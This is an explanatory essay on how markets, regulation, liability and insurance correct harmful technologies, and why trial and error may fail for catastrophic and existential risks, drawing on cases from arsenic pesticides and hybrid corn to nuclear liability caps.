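# How societies spread useful technologies and restrain harmful ones, and why this can fail for catastrophic risks

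## The claim and its main exception

Societies handle most new technology by trial and error. An inventor releases a product, people who find it useful buy or copy it, and if it hurts someone, the victims complain, sue, shop elsewhere or call for a law. The maker then changes the product, a regulator restricts it, or it goes off the market. In this *corrective process*, a technology does harm, people notice the harm and trace it to the technology, and someone with the power to do so changes, limits or withdraws it.

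A broad claim about progress is that because people take up what helps them and push back on what hurts them, a society can permit invention first and correct it later, without having to foresee every danger. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, Adam Thierer (2017) defends a version of this claim called "permissionless innovation", which holds that people should be free by default to try out new technologies and business models, and that "problems, if any develop, can be addressed later". He makes an exception when someone can make a compelling case that an invention would bring serious harm to society. This exception is hard to apply because the usual evidence that a technology is dangerous is that it has already hurt people, and for some dangers that evidence would come too late to use.

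### The five steps

The corrective process has five steps:

1. Harm occurs.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone traces it to its cause.
4. The finding moves a person or body with power, such as a manufacturer, a large buyer, a court or a government.
5. The technology changes, or people use it differently or give it up.

American apple growing went through all five more than once. In the late nineteenth century, growers began spraying their orchards with inorganic pesticides, including arsenic compounds. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, describes how beekeepers soon saw their bees dying. Entomologists tested the complaint by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s, agricultural advisers were telling growers to spray only after the trees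 had finished blossoming, and the growers quickly complied.

Arsenic on the fruit itself took longer to deal with. In 1919 the Boston health department began seizing apples and pears from the western states, some with more than twenty times the residue accepted in world trade. The federal Bureau of Chemistry spent a decade trying to educate growers, with little success. In 1925 newspapers wrongly blamed spray residue for an outbreak of illness in southern New Jersey and Philadelphia. Federal inspectors nevertheless found apples with very high residues, and when the New Jersey growers refused to clean them, officials seized and destroyed the fruit.

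Then a family in Britain fell ill with arsenic poisoning from American apples. Inspectors found contaminated American fruit throughout the country, and British newspapers ran nearly a thousand cartoons, articles and editorials in late 1925 and early 1926. The British government threatened a complete embargo on American produce. In response, the apple shippers' association limited arsenic on fruit for export. Fruit for the home market improved gradually, as growers washed it better and left more time between spraying and harvest.

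The bees got help sooner because killing them also hurt the orchardists. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. When a farmer buys spray from a dealer and it kills the neighbour's bees, the neighbour's loss is an externality. Orchardists, however, needed those bees to pollinate their trees, so they bore much of the cost themselves and had their own reason to listen. They had no comparable stake in the health of a family in Britain until the embargo threatened their sales.

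Governments can intervene in this process after harm has occurred, through rules, damages or bans (*control after the fact*), or before any harm has occurred, by requiring licences or tests or by declaring a moratorium or ban (*control in advance*). Between 1906 and 1976, American chemicals law moved from the first approach towards the second. Under the laws of 1906 and 1910, federal officials could seize a substance only after it had gone on sale across state lines, and they then had to prove in court that it exceeded the legal limit. Congress required testing before sale for medicines in 1938 and for pesticides in 1947. Senator John Tunney promised that the country would "no longer have to wait for a body count" under the 1976 law, which required manufacturers to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least ninety days before they began commercial production of a new chemical.

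Controlling a technology in advance need not mean prohibiting it. By early 1985 the agency had rejected outright fewer than 0.4 percent of the chemicals that manufacturers had reported to it. Morone and Woodhouse could not tell whether the rate was low because few of the chemicals were dangerous, because manufacturers were holding back the worst ones, or because the screening missed some dangerous ones.

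A country can also learn by trial and error to control technologies before they cause harm. The legislators of 1976 knew about recent harm from mercury, lead, vinyl chloride and other existing chemicals, and this persuaded them to screen new ones. Learning this way is possible as long as the country's early errors leave it able to learn.

### The just-in-time strategy

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes the whole approach as a "just-in-time" strategy, in which people mostly allow innovation and respond to problems as they arise. He thinks it has worked well, because it delivers the benefits of new technology while keeping the risks down. He grants that it has handled some large problems badly, such as asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change. But he estimates that for each such example there are "thousands of innovations where existing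 institutions largely overcame ...".

The estimate is an impression, and Nielsen offers no count to support it. But it fits ordinary experience, and Morone and Woodhouse give it some firmer support. They examined how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering research, ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect. They began with the common assumption that regulators had done badly, but were impressed by the strategies they found. No civilian technology had yet caused a catastrophe in the United States. They acknowledged that luck might explain part of this, and that some of the harm might still be to come. They also excluded military technology, which they thought almost surely had greater potential for catastrophe.

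Another weakness of such a tally as a guide to the future is that it gives every failure the same weight, so a badly designed household appliance counts as much as leaded petrol. A thousand successes to one failure is an excellent record if the failure kills a few people or costs a few billion dollars, but a poor one if it destroys the whole society.

Nielsen accepts the just-in-time strategy for the short term but doubts it for the medium term. His talk is about artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task. He fears that such systems would uncover destructive technologies faster than institutions could adapt. A year later, in *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) wrote that without superintelligence he has "considerable faith in human ingenuity" to respond to problems as they arise. His worry is mainly about speed, but an older objection applies even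 when technology advances slowly.

### Bostrom's objection

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (the number of people at risk), intensity (how badly each of them would suffer), and probability (the best current estimate of how likely the bad outcome is). He set probability aside and drew a grid of scope against intensity, which he divided into endurable and terminal. Victims can recover from an endurable risk or find some way to live with it. A terminal risk either kills them or cripples them so badly and permanently that they lose the kind of life they hoped for. A life sentence in prison, for example, counts as terminal for the prisoner.

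| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom's subject is the bottom right-hand cell, which contains *existential risks*. These are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. He classes a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. Many writers use a wider term, *global catastrophic risk*, for any risk of death or damage on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover.

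Bostrom argues that people shaped their attitudes and institutions by trial and error against hazards they met many times, such as dangerous animals, poisonous foods, epidemics, earthquakes, car crashes and wars. These were terrible for the victims, but none threatened the species. Apart from the rare impact of a large comet or asteroid, Bostrom thinks, there was probably no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century. Humanity therefore has no practice with existential risks and cannot gain any by trial and error. "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", he writes, and he calls the reactive approach of watching what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience "unworkable". He asks instead for foresight about new kinds of threat, and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and bear its moral and economic costs.

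He gives three supporting reasons. People may fail to take existential risks seriously because they have never seen such a disaster. Protection against these risks benefits every country, including those that pay nothing, so markets may supply too little of it. The loss would also extend to future generations, which multiplies the harm by an amount that depends on the weight given to people not yet born.

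People can learn from a mistaken prediction only if they survive it, as two predictions about the hydrogen bomb show. In 1946, physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and kill almost everything on Earth, and they concluded that it could not. In 1954, the designers of an American test bomb, Castle Bravo, expected a blast of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium inside it would stay inert. Nielsen recounts that the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Physicists were able to find the mistake about lithium afterwards, but nobody would have been left to find a mistake about nitrogen.

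Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test, which raised a similar fear about the atmosphere, as the first human-made existential risk. Physicists later showed that the disaster was impossible. In his view the test still counts, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time, and some doubt remained then.

The objection holds for extinction itself, but people might still learn from what happens before it. Nielsen considers the sceptics' best reply to be that smaller problems will come first and people will deal with them, as they did when they answered the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol and the spread of nuclear weapons with the non-proliferation treaty. He answers that this works only if new capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and that technology sometimes jumps. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and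 chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis, assured President Truman as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Both sides can accept that nobody can learn from extinction, but they disagree about whether smaller accidents of the same kind will come first and whether anyone will have time to act on them.

### What trial and error needs

Morone and Woodhouse address the same limit by asking when trial and error can work. They name two necessary conditions: the effects of an error must be mild enough to bear, and people must get clear evidence of the error fairly soon. Their examples of environmental harm suggest a third condition, that people can undo the damage.

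Some errors are too large for societies to wait until they happen before acting, since certain environmental policies amount to an experiment on the entire globe and its billions of people. Other errors do lasting damage. A contaminated aquifer can take centuries to recover. Arsenic sprayed in apple orchards also stayed in the soil, even if growers stopped spraying. By the 1920s, some orchard soils held up to 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and newly planted trees were hard to keep alive.

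Delay also causes harm, because people keep using the product while the evidence builds up. Persuasive evidence against DDT, an insecticide, took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Even timely evidence can be hard to interpret. If a city puts more police on patrol and crime falls, the cause may be the patrols, the economy, or the weather.

| Missing condition | Step that fails | Result |
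|---|---|---|
| The error is small enough to survive | Noticing the harm, and every later step | Nobody remains to learn from it, or the survivors can no longer act on what they learn |
| People can reverse the damage | Changing the technology | They withdraw the product but the damage stays, as with arsenic in orchard soil |
| The harm shows itself soon enough | Noticing the harm | Use spreads for years before anyone objects, as with DDT |
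| The evidence is clear enough to read | Tracing the harm to its cause | People blame the wrong thing, as the newspapers did in 1925 |

Most of these conditions are matters of degree, and a society can fall somewhat short of them and still manage. With pesticides, Morone and Woodhouse found that the long delays had slowed learning by trial and error but, contrary to their expectations, had not stopped it. Newer pesticides broke down faster than older ones, and Americans' expected daily intake of one common type, malathion, had fallen below 1 percent of the official limit. They did not call this a triumph, because the harm along the way had been substantial and perhaps partly irreversible. They also doubted that the method would work as well if extended from the about six hundred chemicals in pesticides to the sixty thousand in commercial use.

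A country that learns twenty-five years late that a pesticide is harmful will have suffered sickness and lost wildlife by then, but it can still change its rules. A society can't recover this way from an error that kills the people who would have to correct it.

The table leaves out one step, which is that someone with power must act to correct the error. This may not happen even when the error is small, reversible, quick to appear and easy to trace. After the scandal of 1925 and 1926, everyone concerned knew about the arsenic on American apples, and washing removed much of it. But residues in the United States stayed above the British limit because the farm lobby was strong in Congress.

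## How markets spread useful technologies and which kinds of safety they supply

The corrective process starts with a technology that people already use. In a market economy, most technologies come into use because someone can make money selling them. An inventor needs buyers who value the product at more than its price, and their payments cover the cost of making more of it and improving it. As makers gain experience, their costs and prices fall, so more people can afford the product. Rivals copy what sells, which pushes the price down further.

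Solar panels took decades to go through this sequence. In 1956 one watt of solar capacity cost $1,865 in 2019 prices, according to the World Economic Forum's *Explained* (2020). At that price, a 320-watt panel like those homeowners now put on their roofs would have cost nearly $600,000. Satellite builders were among the few early buyers, because they had hardly any other way to keep a spacecraft powered for years. Since then, *solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity doubled*, according to the Our World in Data piece of that title. At that rate, three doublings roughly halve the price and ten cut it by almost 90 percent.

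This pattern is an example of Wright's law, which links a product's cost to the total amount ever produced. Our World in Data contrasts it with Moore's law, which describes progress in computer chips as a function of time. If growing production is what lowers the cost, a product that nobody buys does not get cheaper, and early customers who pay a high price help lower the price for later ones. The curve alone can't prove that production lowers the cost, since cheaper panels also sell better.

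### The spread of hybrid corn

Economists have a fuller record for hybrid corn, which American farmers began planting on a large scale in the 1930s. Breeders produce hybrid seed by crossing genetically different lines of corn. The hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than the older seed. Seed saved from a hybrid crop loses much of this advantage, so farmers buy new seed every year, which gives seed companies a steady market.

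In each part of the country, the share of corn land planted with hybrids rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the figures for each state and district:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P(t) is the share of corn land under hybrids in year t, K is the ceiling the share reaches, b is the speed of the rise, and a sets the starting date. When b is 1.00, about the rate in Iowa, the share rises from 12 to 88 percent in four years. When b is 0.5, the same rise takes eight years.

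Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributed much of the variation in all three numbers to profit. Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. Southern farmers had reason to wait, because few good hybrids for the South existed before the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each growing region, and seed companies went first to where they expected to sell the most. The commercial business began in the Corn Belt of the Midwest, although a major breeding advance had come from Connecticut. The South's public research stations had also produced little of use, which added to the shortage.

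Once farmers could get hybrid corn seed, they adopted it faster where they stood to gain more. A 15 percent improvement adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels, but only 3 on land that yields 20. The share of corn land eventually planted with hybrids also depended on the gain. By 1959 it was close to 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt, but it levelled off at 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where harvests were poor and unreliable.

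Farmers also tested the seed for themselves. Almost none planted all their corn land with hybrids the first time. They tried a few acres, and within months they could judge from the harvest whether to plant more. If the hybrids had done badly, they would have lost little and could have gone back to the old seed the next spring.

Sociologists had explained the same history by farmers' education, income and personality. Griliches found that measures of living standards did not help to explain why some states adopted the seed faster than others, though he granted that such traits might show which individual farmers adopted it first. He also conceded that the two explanations are hard to separate, because poor farmers tend to be found on poor corn land. Either way, the profits in his account belong to the farmer and the seed company, and his curve does not include costs or benefits to anyone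 else.

### How little innovators keep

When competitors copy an invention, most of the gain from it goes to users. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators in American business outside farming kept only about 2.2 percent of the social value of their innovations from 1948 to 2001.

Nordhaus treated an innovation as a fall in the cost of producing something. At first the innovator can charge nearly the old price and keep the difference, but rivals then learn the method and force the price down. Higher productivity should therefore lead partly to higher profits and partly to lower prices, and he used national data to estimate the split. Innovators captured about 7 percent of the cost saving at the start, and he judged that this share shrank by about 20 percent a year. Because the saving outlasted the profits, innovators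 captured only about 2 percent of its lifetime value, with distant years given less weight. This figure is an average for a whole economy and depends on his judgement of how fast profits fade, but even a share several times larger would leave most of the gain to others.

This estimate helps explain why people could gain so much from inventions whose sellers mainly wanted to make money. It also means that innovators decide whether to go ahead based on a very small part of the consequences. Suppose an invention creates $100 million of value for its users and maker, and the maker keeps $2 million. If it also does $150 million of damage to outsiders, the maker still earns $2 million and the product still sells, but society is $50 million worse off.

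### Why technology has mostly done good

The economist Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in *New Things Under the Sun*, gives three reasons why technology has so far done more good than harm. Inventors profit by serving others, harmful projects struggle to recruit the large teams that invention needs, and the people who try to stop such projects gain better tools as technology advances. He doesn't think these tendencies guarantee a good result, and he names fossil fuels, military research and the use of technology by oppressive states as exceptions.

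Clancy argues that invention is hard work, so people do it only if they expect to benefit, either by using the invention themselves or by trading it. To trade it, they must make something that others want. Hybrid corn is a good example. But this incentive protects only the people who pay. Drivers and power companies got good value from fossil fuels, while the damage from the carbon dioxide fell on everyone. Armies also get what they want when they order new weapons, as do governments that buy equipment to watch their opponents.

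The need for large research teams gives a different kind of protection. Advanced research takes more and more specialists. Someone who wants to cause a disease, unlike someone seeking a cure, has to recruit them in secret, and anyone they approach may refuse or tell the police. Fossil fuel developers did not face this check because they had nothing to hide. Governments can avoid it by paying for secrecy and persuading researchers that the work is justified. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, needed many scientists, but according to Nielsen, only one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left once it was clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb.

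Outside government, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo gives the argument some support. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and it ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. Its attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but as Nielsen recounts, they had limited success compared with what the cult intended. Yet the cult kept the weapons work secret from most of its members.

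Clancy's point about defenders rests on tools such as wiretaps, satellites and sewage testing for new diseases. Useful technologies are easier to develop because people can work on them openly, and in a democracy this tends to strengthen those who act for the public. In a dictatorship, however, wiretaps help the state oppress people. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, expects surveillance to increase risk unless people design it with great care, whereas Bostrom listed it in 2002 among the technologies that could reduce risk. Better instruments helped scientists detect climate change, but detecting it does not by itself make people burn less coal. Defence can also be slower than attack, because it often requires a whole society to act together.

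Of the three protections, Clancy worries most about losing the need for large teams. He imagines "a smart, moderately wealthy, but highly disturbed individual" who develops biological weapons with the help of an AI model trained on the scientific literature. Even an AI with no harmful aims of its own could supply the expertise that once required many cooperative specialists, and the individual would then have no colleagues who might object.

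How much this matters depends on what has held such people back. Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023) cites a 2014 book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that the main obstacle to biological weapons had been the difficulty of the research. For nuclear terrorism, access to materials had been a primary obstacle. AI can more easily help people who lack knowledge than people who lack uranium, though some laboratory skill comes from practice and isn't written down.

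Clancy also estimated whether science still does more good than harm after accounting for these dangers. He first estimated that an average dollar spent on science yields about 70 times the social benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then assumed that faster science would bring forward a period when more people could engineer deadly viruses. If there were no chance of ending civilization, the benefits would outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers caused additional deaths each year equal to less than about 0.15 percent of the population, or around twelve million people in a world of eight billion.

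Clancy estimated the size of the danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-term predictions, and the rest were experts in the relevant fields. The median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert gave about 10 percent. Clancy found that the deaths implied by such forecasts were well below his break-even level.

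The risk of extinction changes the result. The experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. With the experts' figures, faster science is harmful in one version of Clancy's model if the long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, someone would have to value the future enormously to reach that conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. His calculation supports the view that the benefits of science far exceed its ordinary harms, but whether they also outweigh the risk of extinction depends on the size of that risk and the value of the long-run future, and nobody can check either number against experience.

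### Safety that sells and safety that does not

*Market-supplied safety* is safety that customers pay for or that protects a firm's own sales. For example, a company whose toasters electrocute people will soon lose most of its customers. Most companies know this before they start selling, so they have a reason to make their toasters safe from the start. Nielsen puts much of the work on making AI systems do what their users want in the same category.

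Nielsen's main example is air travel. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and within two years three had broken up in the air. Nielsen originally repeated a popular story that blamed the square windows, but he later corrected it as a misreading of the accident report. De Havilland strengthened the cabin, windows and other openings, but the Comet's sales never recovered. Rival manufacturers studied the failures and built safer aircraft. Over the past fifty years, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50.

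Governments also contributed to that fall by licensing aircraft and investigating crashes. But airlines do have a commercial motive to prevent crashes, because passengers can see a crash, know which company to avoid, and fear for their own lives. Even so, airlines supply only the safety that passengers will accept. The deputy head of safety at a major airline told Nielsen that backward-facing seats would be very slightly safer, but airlines do not install them because passengers hate them.

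Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, defines the non-market parts of safety as those that are not in firms' short-term commercial interest to supply. Some of them protect the buyer. Smokers bear much of the harm from cigarettes, but it comes decades later, too late to affect the purchase. Many car companies long opposed seat-belt laws, although seat belts protect the buyer. For this reason Nielsen thinks "externalities" is too narrow a name for the problem. The market can also fail customers who can't see the danger or don't take it seriously.

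Even well-informed customers may have no reason to pay for safety when the harm falls on other people. A driver will pay for better brakes but gains almost nothing personally from a cleaner exhaust. Firms sometimes make a product safer for customers in a way that harms everyone else. Refrigerator makers, for example, replaced ammonia, which leaked and killed people, with gases that damaged the ozone layer.

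Griliches's account of hybrid corn shows why a product that harms people other than its buyers can spread as fast as a harmless one. Suppose a company sells two new kinds of seed that each raise a farmer's profit by $10 an acre, but one also does $30 of damage an acre to people downstream. When adoption starts depends on the company's expected sales, while how fast the seed spreads and how much of the land it eventually covers depend on the farmer's profit. These are the same for both seeds, so both spread in the same way. At Iowa's pace, each goes from 12 to 88 percent of the land in four years. Society gains $10 from each acre of the harmless seed but loses $20 from each acre of the harmful one.

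Suppose the company could remove the damage for $2 an acre and passed that cost on to farmers. They would earn $8 an acre from the clean seed and $10 from the harmful one, so most would choose the harmful one. Society would be $28 an acre better off if they chose the clean one. Some farmers might pay the extra $2 out of conscience, and others because they live downstream, just as orchardists had their own reason to protect the bees. But the more widely a harm spreads, the smaller the share that falls on the person who causes it. A customer whose purchase adds slightly to a danger facing all humanity gets the whole benefit of the product but bears only about one eight-billionth of the added risk.

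A firm that reduced such a danger would face the problem Bostrom raised, that people who pay nothing are protected too. It might still sell masks or vaccines against a pandemic, since these protect the buyer directly, but it could not charge the whole world for preventing an outbreak.

Societies have found ways to provide safety that the market does not. Fire spreads from one building to the next, so an owner who saves money on materials also endangers the neighbours. Nielsen notes that, as of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including safer materials, detection and compliance with the fire code. The code is expensive and many people dislike it, but it requires owners to pay for protection that their neighbours share.

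## How liability and insurance make harm costly, and why the largest harms escape them

Liability law makes people who injure others pay for the damage but, unlike a fire code, lets them choose which precautions to take. A factory owner who expects to pay for neighbouring houses if a fire spreads from the factory has a reason to prevent fires, even if no customer cares about them. Victims can also go to court without first persuading a legislature to pass a law.

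### Negligence and strict liability

Under the rule of negligence, people who cause harm pay for it only if they failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand put this test into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Under the *Hand formula*, someone owes a precaution if

B < p × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, p is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if that accident happens. Suppose a watchman costs $50 a day and would remove a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of a $100,000 accident. The expected loss is $100 a day, so a barge owner who doesn't hire the watchman is negligent. If the watchman cost $150 a day, the owner could leave the barge unattended and would owe nothing for an accident.

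Hand had reasoned similarly in 1932, in a case that Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe in *Catastrophic Liability*. Tugboats commonly sailed without a working radio receiver, but the court found one tug at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. A company therefore can't excuse carelessness by showing that the rest of its industry is careless too. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary safety standards for AI may already carry legal weight, since a court could use them to decide what counts as reasonable.

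Under *strict liability*, people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) traces the modern rule to the 1868 English case of Rylands v. Fletcher. The court held that anyone who keeps something on their land that could do damage if it escaped "does so at his peril". American courts apply the rule to uncommon activities that are dangerous even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

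If the injurer can pay and the court gets the sums right, negligence and strict liability lead to the same precautions. But strict liability also makes the injurer pay for accidents that happen despite those precautions. Suppose a blasting job is worth $600,000 to a contractor and, even with every reasonable precaution, is expected to do $1 million of damage to nearby houses. Under negligence, the contractor takes the precautions, owes nothing and goes ahead, but under strict liability the contractor would expect to lose money and turns the job down.

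The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more when nobody knows what reasonable care would be. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil points out that someone suing for negligence over harm from an AI system would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current American law, not building the system does not count as one. Strict liability removes this requirement. It also rewards developers for finding new precautions, whereas under negligence they can stop at the established ones.

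### How insurers price and police risk

Many businesses buy insurance against the damages they might owe. If a thousand factories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a fire that does $100 million of damage to their neighbours, an insurer that covers all of them can expect about one such fire a year. It therefore charges each factory $100,000, plus an amount for its own costs and profit. If sprinklers would halve the risk, the insurer can offer to cut the premium by $50,000. A manager who would never have budgeted for such a rare fire then has a yearly bill that sprinklers would reduce.

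Insurance also creates *moral hazard*, because owners who no longer pay for an accident have less reason to prevent one. Insurers try to counter this by making customers pay the first part of any loss, inspecting their premises, and refusing cover or claims when customers ignore safety conditions. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) examines when these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

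Insurers have a mixed record of reducing harm. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). In medicine, the Closed Claims Project pooled malpractice claims data to identify best practices, which helped reduce deaths sharply. But insurers have also underpriced policies to compete for customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

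Trout thinks insurers can do the most good with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because market pressure is weakest there and managers are most likely to underrate the danger. But insurers also know least about such accidents. An insurer can learn about factory fires from last year's fires, but it has no past claims for an unprecedented disaster and must work out in some other way how one might happen.

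### When to rely on liability and when to regulate

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) named four considerations for choosing between them. One is whether officials or private parties know more about the risk. A factory owner usually knows the machinery better than an inspector, which favours liability. Another is administrative cost, which often favours liability too, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit safe factories as well as dangerous ones.

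The other two considerations are whether injurers could pay for all the harm and whether they would be sued at all. Regulation looks better when they could not pay in full or would not be sued. Someone who develops cancer twenty years after breathing in a chemical may not know which factory released it, and the company may have closed by then.

These considerations conflict for a new technology that could cause a worldwide disaster. The developer probably knows more about the technology than any official, but could not pay for the damage.

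### The judgment-proof problem

People and firms are *judgment-proof* when they can't pay the full damages they could be held liable for, and so the threat of damages does not fully deter them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects their behaviour. Let x be the amount spent on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss. Society does best when the injurer chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

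x + p(x) × L

But an injurer whose assets, y, are less than L can lose only y. Under strict liability, an injurer who cares only about average costs therefore minimises a different sum:

x + p(x) × y

The smaller y is, the less the injurer spends on care. If y is small enough, the injurer spends nothing.

Suppose a firm has $50 billion in assets and each year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. It could halve this risk by spending $100 million a year.

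| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $10 trillion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Yearly saving from halving the risk | $500 million | $2.5 million |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $100 million | $100 million |
| Net yearly gain | $400 million | −$97.5 million |

The precaution easily passes the Hand formula, but the firm won't take it. Under strict liability, the precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had more than $2 trillion in assets. The firm also has too much incentive to carry on the activity at all. It will go ahead for any yearly profit above $5 million, even though the activity costs other people an expected $1 billion.

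Shavell found that this problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because an injurer who takes proper care escapes liability. In the example, the precaution would save the firm its whole expected payment of $5 million instead of half, but that is still far less than $100 million.

A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm, so a premium for full cover would mostly pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. This works well if the insurer can see how careful each customer is and charge accordingly.

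Compulsory insurance may make things worse if the insurer can't see how careful a firm is. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy on a nuclear plant. Without insurance, the utility could lose its $200 million in an accident, so it might pay for better training. The policy would cover that loss, so the utility may skip the training if the insurer can't tell good operators from bad ones.

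Shavell's other remedies have drawbacks too. A government could allow only rich firms to engage in a dangerous activity, but this would exclude smaller firms that could pay for the expected harm. It could regulate safety directly, but officials would need to know which precautions to require. It could also threaten managers with prison, which might deter people who have little money to lose.

In theory, full insurance would solve the problem for the firm with $50 billion. A fair premium would be $1 billion a year. If the insurer halved the premium in return for the precaution, the firm would spend $100 million to save $500 million. But no insurer has $10 trillion, so an insurer that promised to pay such a claim would also be judgment-proof.

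If the disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to sue, hear the case or pay damages, so the firm's expected payment would fall from $5 million a year to zero. The firm's owners have some reason to be careful because they would die too, but liability gives them no further reason. An insurer would never have to pay a claim for human extinction either, so it can leave that risk out of the premium.

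Johnson contrasts this with the reservoir in Rylands v. Fletcher, whose owner ran a risk at his own peril because he would have to pay for the damage. Catastrophic and irreversible risks are "at everyone's peril", so Johnson looks to the courts' power to forbid an activity before it does harm. His main examples are experiments by American government agencies, which the law largely shields from such lawsuits. The main statute that lets victims sue the federal government allows only for damages after the harm is done, and it exempts decisions about whether an experiment is too risky. Johnson wants judges to review these decisions in advance because he thinks agencies tend to misjudge the dangers of their own research.

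### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power is the main precedent for insuring an industry against accidents that its firms could not pay for alone. In the 1950s, electric utilities and reactor suppliers faced damages of unknown size, and it was widely agreed that they would not build commercial plants without a limit on liability. Congress set one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. In return, reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe how the scheme works now.

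| Layer | Who pays | Amount for each accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Pooled payments | The owners of all large reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 percent more, about $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

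The owners make the pooled payments only after an accident has used up the first $500 million. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Reactors with a capacity below 100 megawatts are not in the pool, and the law caps liability for them at $560 million per accident.

The liability cap for a large reactor depends on how many reactors share the bill and has no direct link to how much damage an accident could do. The cap is about $16.3 billion by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's count of 95 reactors, which includes a closed reactor in California that still takes part in the pool. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) counts 94, which gives about $16.1 billion. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors within four years, according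 to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and each one that joins the pool would add $158 million to the cap.

No American accident has yet used up the first layer. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when private insurers had $140 million of cover available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

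Damage from a worse accident could be several times the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American disaster, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion. Critics of the act call the cap a subsidy, since reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the act gives victims an assured source of money, perhaps sooner than ordinary lawsuits would.

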